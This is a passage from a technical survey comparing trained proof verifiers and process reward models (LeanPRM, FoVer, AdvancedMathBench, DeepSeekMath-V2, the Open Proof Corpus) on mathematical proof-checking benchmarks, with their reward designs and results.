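where $V$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c R_i$. For a sound proof, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it rejects any.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues illustrate this with a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. Step 5 contains the unjustified claim that conjugating $x$ by $y$ leaves it unchanged, meaning $yxy^{-1} = x$. If the verifier flags only step 6, then $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 1/2$, so $R_{\text{step}} = 0.5$. The overall verdict is still right, so the reward is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. The reward would be 0 if the verifier accepted all six steps, and only the 0.3 for the verdict if it rejected all six, because $R_c$ would then be 0.

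A response in the wrong format also earns 0, so the training teaches the format as well as the checking.

### Three copies of one model

Each copy received 500 updates of 64 examples. One trained on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K's human labels, converted to the same format. The third solved problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems, instead of checking solutions, and earned a reward for each correct final answer. This third copy tests whether practice at mathematics is enough to make a good verifier.

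The table gives balanced accuracy on whole solutions for Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, and balanced F1 for ProcessBench. For PRMBench it gives the share of cases where the model found the first error, and for LeanPRM-Bench the share of proofs where the model labelled every step correctly.

| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
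| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 42.5 | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on solving | 71.2 | 41.5 | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 43.3 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 47.4 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 75.3 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

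The PRM800K verifier scores within two points of the best judge on ProcessBench but trails the four judges by 18 to 28 points on the two proof benchmarks. Because the same 4-billion-parameter model produced both results, this is the clearest evidence so far that skill at checking school-level solutions carries over poorly to proofs.

Its main weakness on IMO-GradingBench was accepting flawed proofs. It accepted about 79% of proofs, although only 30% deserved full marks. That rate and its balanced accuracy imply that it accepted roughly 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the flawed ones. It was therefore hardly better than chance at picking a correct proof from several.

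Training on LeanPRM instead of PRM800K added 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench. This closes 42% to 54% of the gap to the LLM judges on Hard2Verify and 33% to 40% on IMO-GradingBench, depending on the judge. The LeanPRM verifier still trails the judges by 8 to 13 points on Hard2Verify and 14 to 19 on IMO-GradingBench. The researchers trained each copy only once, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary between training runs.

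LeanPRM training made almost no difference on ProcessBench, possibly because LeanPRM counts every unjustified step as incorrect and ProcessBench does not. PRMBench consists of altered solutions from PRM800K, yet the LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K verifier on it by 4.1 points, so a verifier doesn't always do best on the kind of problem it trained on. However, PRMBench separates models poorly, since even the best judge scored only about six points above the untrained model.

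A longer run suggests more training would narrow the remaining gap. After 1,582 updates, a LeanPRM verifier scored 79.0 on Hard2Verify, two points below Claude Opus 5, and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, nine points below the weakest judge. But the run used earlier versions of the LeanPRM data until the last 300 updates, which used the final version, so the gain can't be attributed to longer training alone.

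The longer-trained LeanPRM verifier still missed some plain algebraic errors. In one proof of an inequality, an identity in one step had a wrong coefficient. All four judges and the PRM800K verifier caught the error, but the LeanPRM verifier accepted the whole proof.

### Does practice at solving help?

Training the third copy to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it checked proofs no better than the untrained model.

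Other studies are less clear-cut. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three older Qwen models to solve problems, then had them judge another model's answers. Judging accuracy barely changed for the smallest model (45.6% to 46.0%), fell for the middle one (59.8% to 55.2%) and rose for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters (64.5% to 68.8%). Training the same models to judge their own answers instead raised accuracy to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%, so for the largest model, learning to solve problems helped almost as much as learning to judge answers.

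Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found a still closer link when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base only to solve problems. Its ProcessBench scores rose along with its accuracy, and those on GSM8K and MATH rose sharply within the first 80 updates. A base model has had little practice at following instructions, so part of this early rise may come from learning to answer in the required format. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason at length and may have had less to gain.

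Both of these studies tested checking on problems with final answers, so neither contradicts the result on proofs.

### Results by model size

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated the LeanPRM training with a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model. Each cell gives the score before and after 500 updates.

| Parameters | ProcessBench | PRMBench | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
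| 0.6 billion | 3.2 → 34.9 | 3.5 → 27.7 | 22.7 → 54.0 | 3.6 → 61.8 | 48.4 → 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 74.3 → 74.9 | 42.5 → 47.4 | 48.2 → 74.7 | 37.1 → 72.8 | 53.8 → 66.4 |
| 8 billion | 79.5 → 79.3 | 47.6 → 48.0 | 45.7 → 75.0 | 52.4 → 66.7 | 58.4 → 67.2 |

Training improved models of every size on the three sets of proofs. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters added less than a point on LeanPRM-Bench and IMO-GradingBench, so a modest increase in size does not close the gap to the judges. The 8-billion-parameter verifier scored lower on Hard2Verify, mainly because 9% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 2% for the smaller one. Both scored about 75 on the readable answers.

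The smallest verifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 58.4 on IMO-GradingBench, about level with the 4-billion-parameter PRM800K verifier at 57.0. On ProcessBench, where a verifier must locate the error, it scored 34.9 and the larger verifier scored 83.0. A small model can therefore be poor at finding errors in easier solutions and still judge olympiad proofs as well as a larger one, if its training data suits those proofs.

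### Formatting and strictness

Some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. The tests count an unreadable answer as wrong, which explains how the untrained 4-billion-parameter model could score 37.1 on Hard2Verify, below the 50 expected from guessing. If its readable verdicts were no better than guesses, about a quarter of its answers must have been unreadable. If those verdicts were better than guesses, the unreadable share must have been larger. A model that learned the format and then guessed would gain 13 of the 36 points that LeanPRM training added. The effect is larger for the smallest model, which produced well-formed labels for fewer than one in five Hard2Verify proofs before training.

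Formatting may also explain why the copy trained on solving scored 33.6 on Hard2Verify. Training may have made it worse at following the format rather than at checking.

The comparison between LeanPRM and PRM800K is fairer, because both verifiers were trained on the format. But one might simply have learned a more suitable level of strictness. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and tested on 204 other proofs from recent contests. The share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% before training to 54.0% afterwards.

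They then gave it solutions, half of them right, to hard contest problems with known answers. Training hardly changed the share of accepted solutions that were right (60.4% before, 62.6% after), but it cut the share of right solutions that the model accepted from 67% to 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model had mostly learned to reject proofs with missing justifications, not to follow the mathematics better. In line with this, a stricter prompt gave the untrained model a similar result on the contest proofs (57.6%).

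Strictness alone can't explain LeanPRM's lead, because rejecting more proofs at random doesn't raise balanced accuracy. A stricter verifier scores higher only if the additional proofs it rejects are flawed more often than the rest. But it could learn to spot flawed proofs from the way they are written, since sketchy proofs are often wrong. The PRM800K verifier accepted so many flawed proofs that it left plenty of room for this kind of gain.

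### Labels or subject matter?

LeanPRM and PRM800K differ in more than subject matter. Claude models wrote the LeanPRM proofs and Lean labelled them, while an early version of GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions and people labelled them. The 500 updates covered the LeanPRM proofs about three times, but less than half of PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train on the same proofs with labels from an LLM judge, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from practising on proofs.

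*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. The researchers collected 20,904 examples, mostly contest proofs, and labelled the model-written proofs without a proof assistant. Three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples of each kind of proof, and in the kinds that passed, the models' labels matched the human ones 94.3% of the time on average.

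Training on this data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ProofBench from 59.3% to 67.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter model's from 56.9% to 69.4%. So training on judges' labels can also make a verifier more accurate on outside proofs. Much of LeanPRM's advantage therefore probably comes simply from training on proofs. How much is unclear, because Yang and colleagues used different models and labelled whole proofs instead of steps.

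Their results also show that the choice of proofs matters. They compared their verifier with one that other researchers had trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the Open Proof Corpus:

| Training data | Accuracy on Yang and colleagues' test | Accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 70.8 |
| Open Proof Corpus, about 3,000 proofs with human labels | 64.6 | 82.0 |
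| Yang and colleagues' 20,904 examples | 76.8 | 75.7 |

Each verifier did best on the test that matched its own training data. The one trained on the Open Proof Corpus did seven points worse than the untrained model on the other test, even though both tests consist of proofs. A verifier's score on proofs like those it trained on therefore poorly predicts its score on other proofs. This also applies to scores on LeanPRM-Bench, because it comes from the same process and the same Claude models as the LeanPRM training data.

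### How reliable are Lean's labels?

When Lean accepts a step, the label is usually right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled flawed.

A second check traced many of these disagreements to code failures that the second model call had let through. In four classes of error that concern the formal code, Claude judged 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. The researchers removed every proof in these classes, more than a third of the flawed proofs. The two largest remaining classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, make up about half of the flawed proofs that were left. In each of these two classes, Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

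Claude's judgement may be wrong, since judges often let unjustified steps pass. If it is roughly right, the verifier learns from its training data to reject many sound steps. Such noise would normally make training less effective, so it doesn't explain the lead over PRM800K, and cleaner labels might increase that lead. But the noise casts doubt on LeanPRM-Bench, whose flawed proofs were labelled in the same way. A verifier trained on LeanPRM can score points there by reproducing the labelling mistakes.

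This may have happened in a proof that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present as a success for the longer-trained verifier. The theorem is that among any 1985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of $2^9 = 512$ patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 of the proof repeatedly sets aside two numbers with the same pattern, which is possible as long as more than 512 remain. Starting from $n$ numbers, this gives at least $(n-512)/2$ pairs.

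The benchmark labels step 5 an unjustified assumption, but the prose version of that step is sound. The gap is in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can share a square root, since $2 \times 18$ and $4 \times 9$ are both 36, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The Lean code for step 5 already used these roots, which would explain why the label is one step early. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both objected first to step 6 and got no credit, while the LeanPRM verifier flagged step 5 and got full credit.

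### A second test with formally checked labels

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained PRMs on steps written in formal notation and tested them on ordinary prose (*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, 2025). Their method, FoVer, produced 40,000 labelled steps. Half come from logic problems that Z3, an automatic logic solver, can check, and half from grade-school word problems rewritten for Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

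For example, suppose the premises are $A$, "$A$ implies $B$" and "$B$ implies $C$". A solution validly derives $B$ from $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$", then derives $C$ from $B$ and "$A$ implies $B$". $C$ follows from the premises, but not from those last two statements, which can both be true when $C$ is false. Z3 therefore labels the second step incorrect, though a rollout label might well be "correct".

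Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two general models on these labels and tested them on single steps from ProcessBench. The scores below are the percent chance that a model rates a random correct step above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
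| Llama 3.1 8B, FoVer | 81.2 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 75.5 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FoVer | 86.6 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 85.8 |

The improvement was about as large on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, as on GSM8K. Exact labels on easy formal problems can therefore help a PRM judge steps in harder problems written in prose. But the comparison is only with untrained models, so it doesn't show that these labels work better than human ones.

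The benefit was much smaller when the PRMs chose among seven solutions. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen model. On AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, one model picked slightly more right answers than before and the other slightly fewer.

Formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. One task was to find a whole number $x$ with $3/5 < x/7 < 7/9$. The solution rounded the upper limit for $x$ from 5.444… to 5.44, which doesn't change the answer of 5. The Llama model gave this step a score of 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after.

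FoVer is weaker evidence about proofs than LeanPRM because Kamoi and colleagues did not test it on open-ended proofs. They also left out logic problems whose solutions rely on temporary assumptions, as in a proof by contradiction. Their method checks each step on its own, so it can't detect a proof that assumes a statement and never justifies it.

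## Verifiers trained on expert-graded proofs

Developers can also train a verifier directly on experts' grades, rather than on labels from a proof assistant or language model. *AdvancedMathBench* describes the clearest success of this approach, a verifier with 35 billion parameters that scored 82.1 in balanced F1 on a small set of university-level proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Specialised training can therefore make a verifier more accurate than a frontier judge, at least on proofs similar to its training data. The gains have been much smaller on less familiar proofs, and come partly from learning how strict the graders are.

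### Rewarding the right reasons

The researchers needed an automatic grader for ProverBench, their benchmark of 245 university-level proof problems. They had several language models write more proofs of these problems. As they had for VerifierBench, they then gave experts the proofs on which an untrained model's verdicts varied. Adding these to the labels they already had gave them about 2,000 annotated proofs. For a flawed proof, the experts recorded the first fatal error, any smaller slips before it and a suggested correction.

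They then trained that model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on these annotations. It wrote 16 assessments of each proof, and training made the better ones more likely. GPT-OSS-120B decided which were better by comparing each assessment with the expert's notes.

One annotated proof shows how the reward works. The task is to prove that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert called this a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest whole number, since every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so cannot be the largest. An earlier step also mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair.

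| Verifier's assessment of this proof | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it, finds both errors and raises no false objection | 1 |
| Rejects it for the missing existence argument but overlooks the sign slip | 0.75 |
| Rejects it only because of the sign slip | 0.5 |
| Accepts it | 0 |

A reward based only on the verdict would treat the first three assessments as equally good.

The experts had been given doubtful proofs, so most of their annotations described flawed ones, and a verifier trained on them learned to reject too many proofs. The researchers therefore had the original models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections. After DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the results, the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as correct examples. A repaired proof may differ from its flawed original in little except the error, so these pairs could teach a verifier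 to judge the argument rather than the style.

The table shows the effect of adding each component in turn. The researchers tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training and scored only its verdict.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
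| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained with a reward for verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained with a reward for reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| Extra expert annotations added | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the model only for correct verdicts mostly made it stricter. Its rejection rate for invalid proofs rose by 15.7 percentage points, but its acceptance rate for valid proofs fell by 10.6 points, so its balanced accuracy rose by only about 2.5 points. Rewarding correct reasons as well helped it reject almost 5 points more of the invalid proofs without accepting fewer valid ones.

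The repaired proofs made the largest difference, raising the share of valid proofs accepted by 24.6 points while lowering the share of invalid proofs rejected by only 2.8 points. If the model had only become less strict, the two rates would have changed by more similar amounts. However, the researchers added the repaired proofs after the extra annotations had made the model too strict, so the table doesn't show how much the repaired proofs would have helped on their own.

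With a single pass, the finished verifier scored 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.5. It led entirely because it accepted far more of the valid proofs, but GPT-5.5 rejected slightly more of the invalid ones.

### Requiring every pass to accept

The last row of the table uses pessimistic verification, which Huang and colleagues studied in untrained judges. The judge checks the same proof several times, and the proof fails if any check reports an error.

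Suppose one pass catches the error in a flawed proof with probability $p$ and wrongly rejects a valid proof with probability $q$. If the passes are independent and the judge rejects a proof when any pass rejects it, $n$ passes catch the error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and accept the valid proof with probability $(1-q)^n$. With $p = 0.3$, $q = 0.02$ and nine passes, the judge catches the error 96% of the time and accepts the valid proof 83% of the time. A majority vote over the same nine passes would catch the error only 10% of the time, because each pass misses it 70% of the time.

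Huang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On 300 olympiad solutions from IMO-GradingBench, majority voting made almost no difference. Twelve pessimistic passes, with no extra training, raised the balanced F1 of GPT-5-mini from 78 to 87 and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, from 52 to 77.

A cheaper version, called progressive, checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. It scored 85 with GPT-5-mini and 79 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, at less than a third of the cost of twelve full passes.

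Pessimism works best with a judge that rarely reports errors that aren't there. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had passed but GPT-5 had rejected under the progressive method. Nine contained a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had minor faults, and two had been rejected baselessly. Of 20 such rejections by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were baseless.

The *AdvancedMathBench* verifier gained only 3 points from its eight passes because they usually agree. On average, a single pass rejects 77.0% of the invalid proofs, while 85.0% are rejected by at least one of the eight. So when any pass rejects an invalid proof, about nine tenths of the passes reject it on average.

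The rule therefore explains little of the verifier's lead over GPT-5.5, which did not use it. The rule might not have helped GPT-5.5 anyway, since that model already rejected more than a third of the valid proofs. Testing the untrained Intern-S2-Preview-35B with eight passes would be more useful, because that model accepted almost half of the invalid proofs, and Huang and colleagues saw their largest gain in a lenient model of about that size. *AdvancedMathBench* doesn't report such a test, so some of the 20.6 points between the untrained model and the final system might have been achieved without training.

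### What the 94 test proofs can establish

The final verifier's rates are consistent with a test of 34 valid and 60 invalid proofs, in which it accepted 27 of the valid ones and rejected 51 of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5's rates correspond to accepting 21.5 valid proofs and rejecting 48 invalid ones on average. The 11.5-point lead therefore comes from a difference of eight or nine proofs. The sample may also be unusually hard for GPT-5.5, which scored 76.0 on the full VerifierBench.

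The verifier had not seen the 94 proofs in training, but it had probably seen their problems. *AdvancedMathBench* describes the proofs as held-out samples and never states that the researchers held out whole problems. The training data included many proofs of the ProverBench problems, along with the remaining VerifierBench labels. ProverBench and VerifierBench share at least 31 problems, and VerifierBench alone has 91 proofs of them, about three each.

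During training, the verifier could therefore have learned which approaches work for a problem and where proofs of it usually go wrong. This is useful for its intended job of grading new proofs of the same 245 problems, but it makes the score weak evidence of how well the verifier grades proofs of problems it has never seen.

The verifier may also have had an advantage because it receives a reference solution when it grades ProverBench. *AdvancedMathBench* doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had one in this comparison. It is unclear how much difference this would make. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave eight judges reference solutions, and their accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. Mahdavi and colleagues found a larger effect on ProofBench, where giving Qwen3-30B-A3B a reference solution and marking scheme raised the share of its accepted proofs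 that were correct from 39.2% to 60.8%.

### Using a verifier to train a proof writer

A verifier can also be useful without outscoring general judges, if it is good enough to help train another model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this. The verifier gets no reference solution, because the researchers want a method that could work on open problems.

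The training data started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs for them, and experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details earned 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or severe omission earned 0.

In training, the verifier writes an analysis of the proof and then gives a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, a response in the right format earns

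$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error in a proof. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it relies on a false lemma. A verifier that misses the false lemma, marks a correct calculation as wrong and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward.

To discourage the verifier from inventing faults, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' grades of the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then becomes $R_{\text{score}}$ multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier can lose the whole reward if it invents a fault. The *AdvancedMathBench* reward has a similar purpose, but its checking model can read an expert's notes on the same proof, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such notes.

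The extra reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof-writing model. Shao and colleagues had noticed that this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Dekoninck and colleagues found a similar weakness in OpenAI's o3, which judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly but at least 84.8% of the proofs by each of three other models.

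DeepSeek's writer therefore has to assess each proof it submits. Let $s$ now be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's grade for the writer's self-assessment. The reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

A worthless proof that the writer presents as perfect scores 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults scores up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. The writer therefore scores highest if it fixes its mistakes before submitting.

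As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find and people took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the objections. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no objections, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

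The last two rounds of training used no human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. If all the analyses miss an error, this method labels the flawed proof correct and trains the verifier to keep missing that error.

For the hardest contests, the finished system writes 64 proofs of a problem and analyses each of them 64 times. It revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts then graded its highest-scoring proof of each problem:

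| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that it usually identified the real faults in its other attempts.

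These results are good evidence that a trained verifier can guide both training and search on olympiad problems. However, Shao and colleagues did not compare the verifier's accuracy with that of a general judge. The results also depend on the writer's ability and on a lot of computation, with 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision.

On 91 easier problems, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the system's proofs higher than those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model that wrote the proofs had been trained to satisfy that verifier, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experts' grades.

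Other developers have since taken a similar approach. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a 2026 system that combines a trained verifier with repeated revision of proofs. With this system, the company's M3 model scored above the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### Smaller gains on less familiar proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues tested a trained judge more directly. Their Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 contest problems, which 13 former IMO contestants and national finalists marked as correct or incorrect. Two people marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader errs independently with probability $p$, two graders agree with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, so each is wrong about 5% of the time.

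The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Qwen3-8B, on 1,733 of these proofs, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. They tested it on 292 proofs of other problems from the same mix of mostly high-school contests, and on 560 proofs of undergraduate-level Putnam problems. The training data contained almost no undergraduate problems. The table gives accuracy for a single pass.

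| Judge | High-school contests | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.7% | 72.1% |

On the high-school contests, training made a small open model as accurate as o4-mini. When each judge took a majority vote over five passes, the trained model tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 88.1%, and GPT-5 reached 90.8%. Voting added 4.3 points to the trained model's accuracy but 0.6 to the untrained model's. This would make sense if training had replaced a consistent bias towards one verdict with mistakes that were more random, which voting can cancel out.

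Training raised the judge's score by 13.1 points on the high-school contests but by only 2.9 on the Putnam. Dekoninck and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that the skill carries over, but each Putnam score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so that gain may be due to chance. GPT-5 and o4-mini both scored more than 8 points higher than the trained judge on the Putnam.

Shortcuts may also explain part of the trained judge's high score on the high-school contests, since Mahdavi and colleagues found that superficial features of the proofs in the corpus partly predict their labels.

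### Better mathematics or a different standard

A judge can improve its score on proofs by following the mathematics better or by learning how strict the graders are. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two by comparing the effect of training with that of changing the prompt. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the Open Proof Corpus, again rewarding only correct verdicts.

Their default prompt, taken from the corpus, instructed the judge to pass any proof worth at least 5 points out of 7, which allows for small slips. The stricter prompt required a rigorous justification of every step and forbade the judge to fill gaps. Their F1 is the standard one, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct proofs accepted, or TPR). The first three columns of figures come from 204 proofs from recent contests, and the last comes from ProofBench.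 Each verdict is the majority of five runs.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2 | 54.8 |
| Default prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Stricter prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 | Not reported |

On the contest proofs, training raised F1 from 37.2 to 68.8, but the stricter prompt alone raised it to 69.3. Adding training to the stricter prompt lowered the score slightly.

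On ProofBench, training beat the stricter prompt by 5.4 points. The trained judge accepted 66.2% of the correct proofs, compared with 55.8% for the untrained judge with the stricter prompt, at almost the same precision. Training also doesn't require anyone to find the right prompt for each model. The same stricter prompt made GPT-OSS-120B far too severe, cutting its recall on the contest proofs from 99.2% to 45.1%.

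Their test on hard contest problems with known answers supports the same conclusion. The acceptance rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Right-answer solutions accepted | Wrong-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained | 17% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained, stricter prompt | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 50% | 8% |

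Accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a mistake, but rejecting one with the right answer may not be, since the reasoning can still be flawed. The trained model accepted wrong answers less often, but only because it accepted far fewer solutions of either kind, and the stricter prompt had almost the same effect. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about as few wrong answers as the trained model and three times as many right ones. It had written some of these solutions itself, which may have affected its verdicts, but the difference is large.

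Mahdavi and colleagues therefore describe the effect of training as mainly recalibration. They expect that improving mathematical judgement would require harder proofs and longer training.

The *AdvancedMathBench* results partly support this reading. There, too, rewarding only the model's verdicts mainly made it stricter. The larger improvement came after the researchers rewarded correct reasons and added repaired proofs, neither of which Mahdavi and colleagues tried. The verifier then accepted more valid proofs and rejected more invalid ones than the untrained model, which recalibration alone can't explain. But it may have learned a lot about those particular problems, and *AdvancedMathBench* reports no test on unfamiliar ones to rule this out.

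Recalibration more plausibly explains the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5. With one pass, the trained verifier rejected no more invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 did, but it accepted more valid ones. On VerifierBench, almost all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections happened because it was too strict. The trained verifier was trained on about 2,000 examples of what the experts let pass, while GPT-5.5 had only a general instruction to accept a claim if the proof justifies it adequately.

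## What step labels measure, and why that matters for proofs

The verifiers in the last section learned from experts' judgments of whole arguments, whereas most early PRMs learned from rollout labels, which record whether a solution can still reach a known answer. On proofs, these PRMs have to judge something they never learned to predict. That explains only part of their weakness, because PRMs trained on human labels also do worse on proofs. Whoever supplied the labels, proofs are also harder to check because they have to justify their steps and because a longer proof gives a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

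### A false step with a perfect label

Suppose the problem is to find the largest whole number $x$ with $x^2 - x = 6$. A solution states that 3 works, since $9 - 3 = 6$, and that no other whole number does. The second claim is false, because $-2$ also works. But anyone who continues from this step will answer 3, which is correct. If all eight continuations reach 3, the soft label is 1.00 and the hard label is 1. In a proof that the equation has only one whole-number solution, the same step would invalidate the proof, because the claim is false.

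Valid steps can be mislabelled too. On a hard problem, the model that writes the continuations may rarely reach the right answer, even from a valid step. If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the step's hard label is then "incorrect". On an easier problem, the model may recover from a flawed step, which then gets the label "correct". The label therefore depends on the problem's difficulty and the model's ability as well as on the step. Zheng and colleagues add that labels based on one model's continuations may be a poor guide to steps that other models write.

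Zhang and colleagues distinguish a reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. Training on rollouts produces a value model. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers deliberately define PRMs this way. The prediction helps a search system choose which unfinished solution to continue, but it is misleading when people treat it as a judgement of validity. Pandit and colleagues write that PRMs only measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, which is too broad because the annotators of PRM800K judged the steps directly.

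The rollout label has no useful definition for a proof. If researchers used the statement to be proved as the known answer, every step would get the label 1, including the false ones. Counting only the valid continuations would require a reliable proof checker, which the labels were meant to produce.

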